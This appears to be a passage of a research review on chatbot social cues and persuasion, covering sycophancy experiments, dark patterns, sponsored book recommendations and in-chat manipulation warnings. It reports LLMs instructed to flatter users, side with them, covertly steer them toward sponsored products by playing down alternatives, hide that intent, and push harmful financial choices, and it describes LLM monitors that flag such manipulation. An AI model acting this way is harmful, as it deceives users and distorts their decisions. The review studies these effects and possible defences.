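A later study, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, found no effect in adults aged 18 to 29 but did find one in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. This counts against the 1994 result being a fluke. The study attributes the age difference to familiarity, which has made younger people less sensitive to social cues from computers. But people in their forties have also used computers for decades, so years of use cannot fully explain the difference. It may also depend on what computers were like when people first learned to use them. The 43-to-51 group were at school or university when the Stanford experiments took place. The peak in such a narrow age band may also be partly chance.

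*I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues, 2012) was a less exact retest of the reciprocity result. Psychology students ranked items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert. A helpful computer appeared to search 647 database entries, gave relevant facts and awarded 47 points out of 50. An unhelpful one appeared to search 89 entries, gave irrelevant facts and awarded 13 points. The students could then rank sets of colours by brightness as a favour to the computer. Among the 54 students in the analysis, those with the helpful computer did not do significantly more favours than those with the unhelpful one.

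This is weaker evidence against reciprocity than it appears. Gerritsen and colleagues had no second computer, so they did not test the comparison that produced 11.0 against 5.9. Their participants did 10.9 favours on average, but the standard deviation was 11.5, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also excluded seven people who had done very many favours, on the assumption that they were outliers, but these may have been the people most inclined to reciprocate.

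Experiments on flattery have had somewhat better results. Miura and Nittono's *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection* reports two experiments in Japan. In the second, based on the animal-guessing game, praise made people calmer and more relaxed, but they liked the praising computer no more than a neutral one, and they liked a critical computer less. In the first, a quiz, the computer sometimes suggested that the participant's answer was wrong. Praised participants changed their answers an average of 1.2 times out of seven, against 2.1 for those who received no comments. The difference was not statistically significant, and the result gives no sign that flattery makes people more compliant. Some participants found the praise hard to believe or irritating, and Miura and Nittono suspected that they had taken it as sarcasm.

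Miura and Nittono also describe a 2008 experiment in which flattery from an on-screen character made people like and trust the computer more, but again did not make them accept more of its suggestions. So flattery had fairly consistent effects on people's feelings, less consistent effects on their opinions of the computer, and no detectable effect on whether they followed its advice.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

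The Stanford computers could praise a question without understanding it. An LLM chatbot can respond to what somebody has written, so it can agree with an opinion as well as compliment the person who holds it. These two forms of sycophancy can occur separately. If Ana writes that German washing machines are overrated, the chatbot can call this a shrewd observation and still disagree, or it can agree without complimenting her.

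Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and praise independently in an experiment with 224 people in the United States. Participants spent about six minutes discussing self-driving cars with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two versions of the chatbot began with a balanced overview, then adopted the user's view and gave only the arguments for it. The other two kept presenting both sides. Within each pair, one version was complimentary, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other avoided praise and emotion.

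Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Agreed with the user | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic but made the complimentary one seem less authentic. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal as genuine but suspect a strategy when they see two together. The persuasion knowledge model would predict this if a compliment makes the agreement easier to recognise as a tactic. The result also means that less obvious sycophancy, such as agreement without compliments, may be more effective.

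The interaction was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in authenticity, and Sun and Wang had planned their sample size to detect a considerably larger one. Participants also saw little difference between the chatbots' manners, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral versions 4.81. The evidence on trust is indirect, because it comes from a statistical model in which manner and agreement affect authenticity, and authenticity affects trust. Participants' attitudes to self-driving cars did not change overall.

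Agreement had clearer consequences when people asked for advice about their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models sided with users more often than people did. They then ran three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, to test how such replies affect recipients.

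In the first two experiments, about 1,600 people imagined themselves as someone whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Each read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people had an eight-round conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. Cheng and colleagues had instructed one version of the chatbot to affirm what the person had done and the other to disapprove. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

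After the live conversations, participants whose chatbot had taken their side rated their belief that they were in the right about one point higher than other participants did, a relative increase of 25%. Their willingness to repair the relationship was half a point lower, or 10%. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants' belief that they were right rose by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. Cheng and colleagues also analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of participants who had received disapproving responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

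Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, rating its ability and integrity 6% to 9% higher, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it had only endorsed what they had already told it. The effect on their judgement was stronger among those who considered the model objective. Cheng and colleagues think attention to other people plays a part, since the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

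These experiments compare approval with disapproval, not with silence or neutral advice, so the gap could come from approval making people surer of themselves, disapproval making them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. They also measured intentions immediately after a single exchange, so nobody knows how many participants later apologised. Even so, a one-point difference is substantial for a real quarrel after eight rounds of chat.

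Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect of tone in one of their experiments with imagined disputes, making half the replies warm and informal and half neutral and machine-like. The chatbot's approval affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but its tone had no significant effect on either. Tone did affect one measure of trust, as agreement raised people's belief in the chatbot's integrity less when the tone was warm. That result was barely significant, but it is consistent with Sun and Wang's finding that compliments make agreement look less sincere.

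The flattery in Cheng and colleagues' study differs from the kind that Fogg and Nass studied. Fogg and Nass's participants had been told that the compliments were random, and still responded warmly to the computer. Cheng and colleagues' participants had no such warning, and could reasonably take the chatbot's approval as evidence that they had behaved well. A person who takes bad advice because it seems impartial has misjudged the adviser, whereas CASA describes an automatic social response.

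### Warmth, voices and human-likeness

Companies can also make a chatbot friendlier without changing what it recommends. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested two ways to do this with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. A panel of experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, at the expense of other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

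The assistant used the same counterarguments in every condition. The warm version opened by praising the question and added emojis. The contextualised version explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, so an accountant might read about flood risk in terms of bookkeeping.

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and contextualisation alone each weakened the effect by about 7 points, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may seem natural from a warm assistant but out of place from a neutral one. Praise and tailoring may also have made the intention to persuade more noticeable, and the emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent.

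These effects were smaller than the study could reliably detect, and the separate effects of warmth and contextualisation were no longer significant once Yazan and colleagues controlled for the answers' length and readability. Participants rated the plain assistant's warmth at 4.5 out of 7, so it was not cold. The safest reading is that extra warmth gave no advantage.

The participants' decisions differed much less between conditions. Of those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% went against the experts and rejected it after the chat, depending on the condition, and these differences were not significant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it. Neither warmth nor contextualisation detectably changed trust. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly relied on the assistant more, although they considered it less competent. The experiment had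 no group that reconsidered the budget without talking to an assistant, so it does not show exactly how much the chat contributed, but decisions moved strongly in the direction the assistant argued for in its three bullet points. Participants also had nothing at stake, so the result may not hold for decisions that affect them.

Sidney Scott-Sharoni, then a doctoral student in psychology, found a similar gap between liking an agent and following it, according to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025). In the first of four experiments, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answer and could then change their own. The more human-like they considered the agent, the less often they changed their answers to match. In the second experiment, people faced moral choices, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharged them. They liked a human-like voice agent better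 but followed a robotic one more.

The third experiment was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Participants cooperated less over time with a human-like agent that did not cooperate, while cooperation stayed steady among those who faced a robotic agent. This resembles the retaliation that Fogg and Nass observed in 1997. Retaliation is also a social response, so people may respond socially to a human-like agent without becoming more obedient. In the last experiment, a driving simulation, participants did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

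Scott-Sharoni's explanation is automation bias, the tendency to consider machines more objective than people. A chatbot that seems more human would then lose some of this advantage. This explanation fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that perceived objectivity strengthened the effect of sycophancy. However, the university's account gives no sample or effect sizes, and the trivia result is a correlation with participants' own ratings. Participants might have rated the agent as more human because they already doubted its answers.

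Human-like cues can differ in their effects. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues varied two cues in a study of 1,485 American adults (*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, 2026). Participants submitted ready-made questions about health, medication, travel, careers and cooking to what looked like an LLM but gave scripted answers. Some only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

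The voice made the system seem more human-like, but by less than one point on a 25-point scale. The same answers also seemed slightly more accurate when people heard them. Saying "I" did not make the system seem more human, which counts against the advice that chatbots should avoid the first person so as not to mislead people. However, a single pronoun in a set phrase is a much weaker cue than a whole conversation.

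Age mattered more than either cue. Participants aged 18 to 26 found the system the least human-like and the least trustworthy, while those aged 43 to 57 rated it more trustworthy than average. This partly matches the age pattern in the politeness experiment, although Cohn and colleagues measured something quite different. These age differences are another reason to be careful about generalising from students.

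In 2024 Mateusz Dubiel, Anastasia Sergeeva and Luis Leiva at the University of Luxembourg tested synthetic voices in decision-making tasks and concluded that vocal cues directly affected what users chose, according to *Dark Patterned Voices Manipulate Users* in Communications of the ACM. If they are right, a company could steer customers through how the voice sounds, even if the text of its recommendations were balanced.

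Results from a wider literature review are also mixed. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025, only five of which concerned anthropomorphism, or attributing human qualities to non-human things. In one, a mismatch between an agent's voice and appearance did not affect trusting behaviour. In another, human-like explanations inspired no more trust than other explanations. In a third, describing an adviser as human-like affected whether people accepted its advice only when the researchers controlled for how competent it seemed.

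The two positive findings need qualification. People who considered their own voice assistant more human-like also trusted its integrity more, but this was a survey of existing users, and their trust may have led them to see the assistant as human-like. In the other study, warmth raised trust more than competence did when the chatbot was human-like, but less when it was machine-like. As in the experiments by Sun and Wang and by Yazan and colleagues, the effect of one cue depended on the others. A company that adds a friendly greeting to its chatbot therefore cannot predict the effect from studies of friendly greetings alone.

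The findings are also harder to interpret because 24 of the 33 studies measured trust only by asking people about it. A questionnaire alone would not have shown the gap that Scott-Sharoni found between liking an agent and following it.

### Which social effects hold in chat

People trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them, and they become surer that they are right. This is the best-supported effect in chat, and it appeared in three large, preregistered experiments, including one with live conversations about real conflicts. The effect depends more on what the chatbot says than on its manner, so it gives only limited support to CASA. Ana's retailer would probably gain more from a chatbot that endorsed her existing preference for the $900 machine than from one that greeted her with a smiling emoji.

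Praise and warmth still affect how people feel. Sun and Wang's chatbots gave people a stronger sense of dealing with someone when they praised them, just as praise from computers put people in a better mood in the 1990s. It is much less certain that these feelings make people easier to influence. Warmth did not make people more likely to take advice in the Japanese, British or Georgia Tech experiments, and sometimes it seemed to make them less likely to. The first prediction, that social cues raise trust even when people know they face a machine, therefore holds only for some cues and some kinds of trust.

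Politeness to a plain desktop computer seems to have disappeared among young adults. This contradicts the strongest version of CASA, in which everyone responds socially to minimal cues regardless of experience. It does not show how people treat an LLM chatbot, which gives far more cues than a machine that called itself "this computer". None of the chatbot experiments above repeated the same-computer/different-computer comparison. A researcher could have people work with a chatbot, then have either that chatbot or an identical one with another name ask them how well the first had done.

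The same change would allow a proper test of reciprocity. Heyselaar mentions a study that found reciprocity towards Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, but researchers have not yet tried the full 1997 design, with good and poor help and a second machine, on an LLM. The result would matter commercially because a chatbot that has helped someone for half an hour is well placed to ask for personal data or a sale. None of these chatbot experiments included the most striking condition of the flattery study either, in which people knew that the praise was meaningless. Including that condition would show whether telling users that a chatbot flatters everyone is enough to protect them.

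## Experiments on deceptive design, from web pages to shopping chatbots

People who know about a trick may still fall for it. Researchers studied this on deceptive web pages before anyone tested it with LLM chatbots, and they started by measuring how well the tricks work.

### A sham offer on a web page

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reported two large experiments on American adults. In the first, people answered survey questions about privacy and then read that the survey company had enrolled them in a plan to protect their data and monitor their credit history. The plan would be free at first and later cost a monthly fee. Participants did not know that the plan was fictitious and had reason to treat their decision about it as real.

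The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the offer. The control version let them accept or decline. The mild version offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options", and people who chose "Other options" had to state that they did not want to protect their data and then give a reason. The aggressive version also made people who still declined sit through several screens about identity theft, followed by a confusingly worded final question.

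In the control group, 11.3% of participants accepted the plan. Acceptance rose to 25.8% with the mild version, which added a few words and clicks, and to 41.9% with the aggressive version, which applied sustained pressure.

The aggressive version also angered people, while the mild version provoked no comparable backlash. This partly supports the prediction that heavy-handed tactics reduce trust, although people can be angry at an offer without distrusting the company. It also suggests that a business risks little backlash from customers if its tricks are mild. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated people.

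In the second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual designs. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to declining increased sign-ups the most. Loaded language and claims about how many others had signed up had a moderate effect. Messages urging people to act at once did not increase sign-ups.

### Recognising a design without resisting it

Customers might protect themselves if they could spot these designs. Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, showed 406 British adults ten screens based on real online services. Nine of the screens contained deceptive patterns. Each screen disappeared after 10 to 40 seconds, and participants then described anything on it that might influence them and what they thought the company wanted to achieve.

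Most participants (59%) correctly identified the design on at least five of the nine screens, but some designs were much easier to recognise than others. On a hotel page that claimed high demand and only two rooms left, 84% recognised the pressure, and 71% recognised a button that shamed people for declining, much like Amazon's "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Only 16% fully recognised the design on a screen that obscured how to delete an account, and only 14% did so on a screen that used a single button to collect consent for several things.

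These figures are discouraging beside Luguri and Strahilevitz's results, because people may be best at noticing the designs that influence them least. Hidden information and trick questions were among the most effective designs in the sham offer, but participants in Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues' study found an example of them hard to spot. Pressure to act quickly was easy to spot but did not increase sign-ups. The comparison is loose, since each study tested only particular examples.

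Recognising a design was not reliably associated with feeling able to resist it. After explaining each design, Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues asked participants how likely it was to influence them, on a scale from −2 to 2. Autoplaying videos scored highest (0.72), although about half the participants had recognised the design. The hotel page came next (0.39). People who recognised more designs considered themselves slightly harder to influence. General awareness that websites can influence users' choices made no consistent difference.

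These ratings are people's guesses about themselves and may be too high or too low. Participants worried more about other people than about themselves, which suggests that some underestimated their own vulnerability. But they also expected the hotel page to sway them somewhat, whereas the urgent messages in the sham offer had no detectable effect. In the sham-offer study, less educated people accepted the mild version more often. In the rating study, participants who had not gone beyond high school recognised fewer designs, which might help explain that result, but they did not rate themselves as easier to influence.

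The long-term harm to a company is less clear. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues cite Maier and Harr's assumption that deceptive patterns gradually erode customers' trust in a brand, but they could not test it in their own survey because they had removed the brand names from the screens.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot

An early experiment with a shopping chatbot also found that noticing an influence only partly protected people from it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), people discussed two products with an assistant based on GPT-4 before an imaginary purchase. The assistant steered some people towards one product and the rest towards the other. The researchers estimated that reversing the direction would have changed about 36% of the choices. Among participants,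 39% did not notice the steering, and it had a weaker but still significant effect on those who did.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this on a larger scale and with a more realistic choice. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers had randomly designated one in five books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better than the others on average. People who chose without regard to sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

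Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top of each page of results. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading LLMs and displayed its recommendations in a row that users could swipe through. In the simplest chat condition, sponsored books came first in the row, but every book kept its original description. In the other three, the researchers also instructed the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books. In one of these, they warned participants beforehand and labeled each promoted book "Sponsored". In another, they told the model to hide its intention.

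| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

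Chat alone made little difference, and the 4.4-point gap between the search page and the neutral chatbot could easily be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade users added another 34 points. The five models did not differ detectably, so the effect does not depend on one company's product.

No group saw a search page that included the chatbot's sales talk, so the result does not show that conversation itself persuades better than a web page.

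The detection score is the percentage of books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero, which largely explains the low averages. When the model persuaded people without labels or concealment, only 22.3% reported any bias, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. When it concealed its intention, 14.6% reported bias.

Concealment also made the chatbot less persuasive, reducing the share who chose a sponsored book by about 20 points. A retailer might accept this, since the concealed version still beat neutral placement by 14 points and few customers noticed it. Companies faced a similar trade-off with the mild version of the sham offer, which produced fewer sales than the aggressive version but no backlash.

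### Playing down the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues then analysed how the models had persuaded people. When a model persuaded openly but without labels, it used superlatives and emotional language more often for sponsored books than for the others, by 96 percentage points. It also tailored its descriptions of sponsored books to the reader more often, by 65 points, and made them 67 words longer on average. The models rarely made outright false claims.

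The models also made the unsponsored books look worse. Compared with sponsored books, these got caveats and warnings 55 percentage points more often and flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often.

Playing down the alternatives best predicted whether a conversation ended with a sponsored choice. In a statistical model, caveats about unsponsored books had the largest coefficient, at 20.9 percentage points, followed by perfunctory descriptions at 18.9 and personalisation at 11.8. Praise had no detectable association with sponsored choices, probably because nearly every sponsored book received it, which left little variation to analyse.

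This does not prove that the caveats caused the choices. The models adapted their techniques to each user, so a chatbot may have been less likely to discuss the other books properly when the reader already liked a sponsored one. A stronger test would randomly assign chatbots to either praise the sponsored book or belittle its rivals.

If the finding is right, Ana's chatbot could sell her the $900 washing machine without exaggerating its merits. It could deceive her using only true statements, for example by mentioning that some owners find the $600 machine noisy and saying little else about it.

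### What people thought of their choices

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, and the differences between conditions were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots generated genuine conviction, because people the chatbots had actively persuaded valued their books as much as everyone else did. This is a generous reading, since roughly two-thirds of participants preferred the dollar. The result does suggest that persuaded participants did not want their books much less than other participants wanted theirs.

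The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the book barely changed in the search group, but it fell by 3.2 percentage points in the neutral chat group and by about 5 points in each group whose chatbot had tried to persuade people. A 5-point drop equals about one in seven of those who had first kept their books.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that trust built in dialogue may be unusually fragile once people discover a commercial motive. Search and active persuasion differ fairly clearly, but people whose chatbot had argued for a sponsored book also had more to object to than people who had only seen it at the top of a page. Search and neutral chat are a fairer comparison, and the difference between them is only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

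Participants also chose quickly, spent none of their own money, and used the chatbot only once. People may examine a $900 purchase more carefully than a free book. On the other hand, a real advertiser could match products to customers instead of choosing them at random, which might make persuasion more effective.

### Why a label may fail inside advice

Disclosing the sponsorship did not work well as a remedy here. With labels and a warning, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. The margin of error for the difference runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1, so disclosure may have helped somewhat, but even a 12-point reduction would have left most of the chatbot's influence intact. The comparison is also less secure than one within a single experiment, because the labelled condition ran about two weeks after the unlabelled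 one.

One likely reason is that a label marks only the sponsored product, while much of the persuasion is in how the chatbot describes its rivals. An advertisement on a web page usually occupies its own space, so a shopper who distrusts it can scroll past, and the rest of the page is unaffected. In a chat, the same model promotes the sponsored book and describes the alternatives. Shoppers who see the label and discount the praise will still compare the book with others that the chatbot has played down.

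If the retailer labels the $900 machine "Sponsored", Ana may ignore the chatbot's praise for it. But she has little reason to doubt the remark about the noisy $600 machine, because that machine has no label.

The transcripts fit this explanation. The models used nearly the same techniques with or without labels, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The detection score of only 35.1% is harder to explain, because the labels were in plain view. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the labels but did not consider them when judging the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that an openly labelled promotion did not count as bias, in which case the score understates how many people understood the labels.

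Disclosure can even backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest gave biased advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A customer may feel awkward rejecting a recommendation when doing so implies that the adviser is dishonest. It is uncertain whether people feel this awkwardness with a chatbot, though CASA would predict that some do.

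None of this shows that labels work well on ordinary websites. Salvi and colleagues did not test a labelled search page, and they note that many people struggle to identify advertisements there too. A direct test would add the same labels to a search page and a chat, keep the descriptions equally persuasive, and compare how much the labels reduced how often people chose sponsored products in each.

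Salvi and colleagues think labels are necessary but not enough. They also suggest measures that would not depend on Ana noticing anything. Regulators could require companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial goals, let independent auditors inspect the instructions given to the model, or restrict the techniques it may use.

### Warnings during the conversation

Another approach is to warn people about particular statements as they read them. *From Awareness to Action* (2023) had already tried something similar for websites. It combines help in recognising deceptive patterns with a way for users to alter the page, partly because Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues had found that awareness alone was not enough. This is harder in chat. Removing a countdown timer leaves a working page, but deleting a slanted sentence about the $600 machine does not give Ana the fair description she needs.

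Smith and colleagues tested in-chat warnings about manipulation with 488 people in the United States. Participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. They did not know that the researchers had instructed it to push them towards harmful choices, such as risky financial decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags under its manipulative replies then named the kind of pressure it was using. People who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

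Participants rated a statement related to their topic from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those with warnings moved 3.3. The shift was 78% smaller with warnings, a difference of 12 points (margin of error from about 8 to 16).

The warnings also lowered trust. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the chatbot's good intentions at 3.5 with warnings and 5.0 without. The warnings lowered ratings of its ethics and reliability more than ratings of its capability. This fits Mayer and colleagues' view that ability and integrity are separate grounds for trust. Participants' intention to follow the chatbot's advice also fell, but by less than their ratings of its ethics.

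Even with the warnings, people went along with the conversation in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. Those who went along more often also shifted further towards the chatbot's position, though they may have been more inclined to agree from the start.

The main limitation is that the warnings relied on the chatbot disclosing its own plans. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and hidden goal to use, and the interface showed this plan to the user. A retailer that wanted to deceive its customers would not provide this information. Smith and colleagues also had an LLM identify the tactics from the text alone, but its labels matched those of human readers barely more than chance. The two human readers agreed only moderately with each other, so part of the problem is that people differ over what counts as manipulation.

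A separate monitor was more successful in an experiment with more obvious tactics. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. They scripted the chatbot to use ten manipulative moves, each followed by a decision. In one, it described a hotel warmly and at length, then described a cheaper, better-rated one in a single plain sentence. A second LLM read each exchange, and when it detected manipulation, an animated dog beside the chat barked and displayed a warning.

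An experiment tested ways to help people resist a chatbot's manipulative recommendations. Two groups saw warnings during the chat. One could dismiss them, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. Two other groups learned about the tactics in advance but saw no warnings, and a control group had no help. The control group followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 53.7% in the group that could dismiss the warnings, 63.0% in the group that had to reply, and about 60% in the two groups taught in advance.

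Only the dismissible warnings produced a statistically significant reduction. With 30 people in each group, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 8 to 28 points. The study was too small to show that dismissible warnings work better than compulsory replies or advance lessons.

Half the control group chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the warnings. The chatbot had favoured that hotel partly by saying little about the alternative, much as the chatbots in the book experiment did. A warning about unequal descriptions might therefore work where a label on one product fails. But only about 15 people in the control group and 4 in the other group chose that hotel, and the booking was imaginary.

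Participants could also flag any message they considered manipulative. Four in five never flagged a manipulative message, and the group with dismissible warnings did not flag significantly more than the control group, although it followed fewer of the recommendations. According to the persuasion knowledge model, a tactic weakens once people recognise it. Participants may have become more cautious without identifying particular tactics, or may have recognised the tactics and not bothered to click the flag.

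General caution can also lead people to reject good advice. During the experiment, the monitoring LLM's assessments did not match the researchers' script on about one turn in five, mostly because it flagged manipulation where they had planned none. Some of these flags may have been correct, since the chatbot could have manipulated participants in unplanned ways, but others were probably false alarms. Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured compliance only with manipulative recommendations, so their results do not show whether participants also rejected good advice. Smith and colleagues tested only a manipulative chatbot. To find out whether warnings help people judge when to trust a chatbot or simply lower trust, researchers would need to give the same warning system to people using an honest one.

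Both experiments also lasted a single session. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues point out that people soon get used to repeated warnings and stop responding to them. Ana might look again at the $900 machine after the first warning, but after a week of false alarms she may well have muted the warnings.

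## Experiments comparing conversation with static text

In the book-shopping experiment, chatbots sold far more sponsored books when they argued for those books, but no group read the same arguments on an ordinary page. Other researchers have compared persuasion through conversation and through text, mostly on political opinions and conspiracy theories rather than products.

### How much conversation adds

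Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, made the largest comparison of conversation with static text as part of three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to an LLM instructed to persuade them of it, and rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by one of the same models.

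Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points further than reading a message it wrote. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points. These are relative increases of 41% and 52%, which implies that the messages shifted opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because many psychologists expected believers to resist evidence. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with an LLM reduced belief by about 20% among 2,190 believers, and that the effect was still present two months later. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examined which parts of the conversation mattered. In one of its two experiments, 903 Americans described a conspiracy theory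 they believed and their reasons for believing it. Some then discussed it with an LLM that argued against it. Others received a single message from the LLM that addressed their reasons, and a control group chatted about something else, such as cats and dogs.

Average belief started at about 81 out of 100. It fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in the control group. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a margin of error from 58% to 101%. This is closer to the political result than the headline figures suggest, since the 200-word messages had 71% and 66% of the conversations' effect. More people dropped out of the conversation group (5.1%) than the single-message group (0.8%). If the dropouts are assumed not to have changed their belief, the gap between conversation and message shrinks from about 3 points to 2.

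In the shopping experiment, moving from a search page to a chat did little to increase how often people chose sponsored books. That result need not contradict these findings, because the page and the chat were both neutral, and the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first without arguing for them. The experiment showed the effect of adding persuasion to a chat, whereas the political experiments showed the effect of delivering persuasion through a chat instead of static text. To measure both effects, researchers would need a neutral page, a neutral chat, a persuasive page and a persuasive chat.

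### Policy, money and health

Akbulut and colleagues found that the advantage of chat also depends on the subject. They compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro with information cards, both of which argued for only one side. In the policy studies, participants considered a political proposal from their own country. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies, they chose between two fictional food supplements. The researchers then asked participants for commitments, some of which would cost them part of a cash bonus.

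| | Beliefs, compared with the cards | Commitments, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Chat strengthened and reversed more opinions | More people agreed to sign a petition, but there was no detectable effect on donations |
| Finance | Chat strengthened and reversed more opinions | More people invested bonus money, but there was no detectable effect on requests for financial advice |
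| Health | Chat with manipulative instructions reversed more opinions, while chat without them strengthened fewer | No detectable effect |

The cards may explain part of the weak result in health, since they persuaded more people there than in the other two domains. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, the policy cards like summaries of search results, and the finance cards like analysts' opinions. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. A chatbot may therefore be more persuasive than one leaflet but less persuasive than a better one, a problem Fogg saw in comparing program X with pamphlet Z.

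Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants were more alike. In policy and health, Indian participants made commitments more often, but their beliefs strengthened less often. Nobody yet knows why, but these differences suggest that the British and American results in this section may not hold elsewhere.

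The study tested two versions of the chatbot, one instructed to use manipulative cues and one given only a goal. An LLM checked the policy conversations for eight such cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the first version and 8.8% of replies from the second. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded about policy. The version with manipulative instructions strengthened more opinions in finance and reversed more in health, so a model's use of manipulative cues did not consistently predict their effect.

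Some cues may make a chatbot less persuasive. In the policy conversations, people changed their minds less often when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned other people. These are only correlations. A chatbot may resort to guilt when somebody is already resisting, which would produce the same pattern even if guilt had no effect. Still, they give Ana's retailer little reason to expect much from the remark about careful parents.

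### LLMs against human persuaders

If the persuasion comes from conversation itself, human persuaders should benefit from it as much as LLMs do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared LLMs with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the LLMs' favour, which is practically zero.

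Hölbling and colleagues examined why the individual results varied widely. Format alone did not significantly affect how LLMs compared with people. Once the analysis also accounted for the model and the topic, LLMs did about half a standard deviation worse against people in single messages than in conversations. However, the analysis estimated the effects of five factors from only 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may have fitted peculiarities of those studies. It also compares LLMs with people, so it cannot show whether an LLM is more persuasive in a conversation than in a single message.

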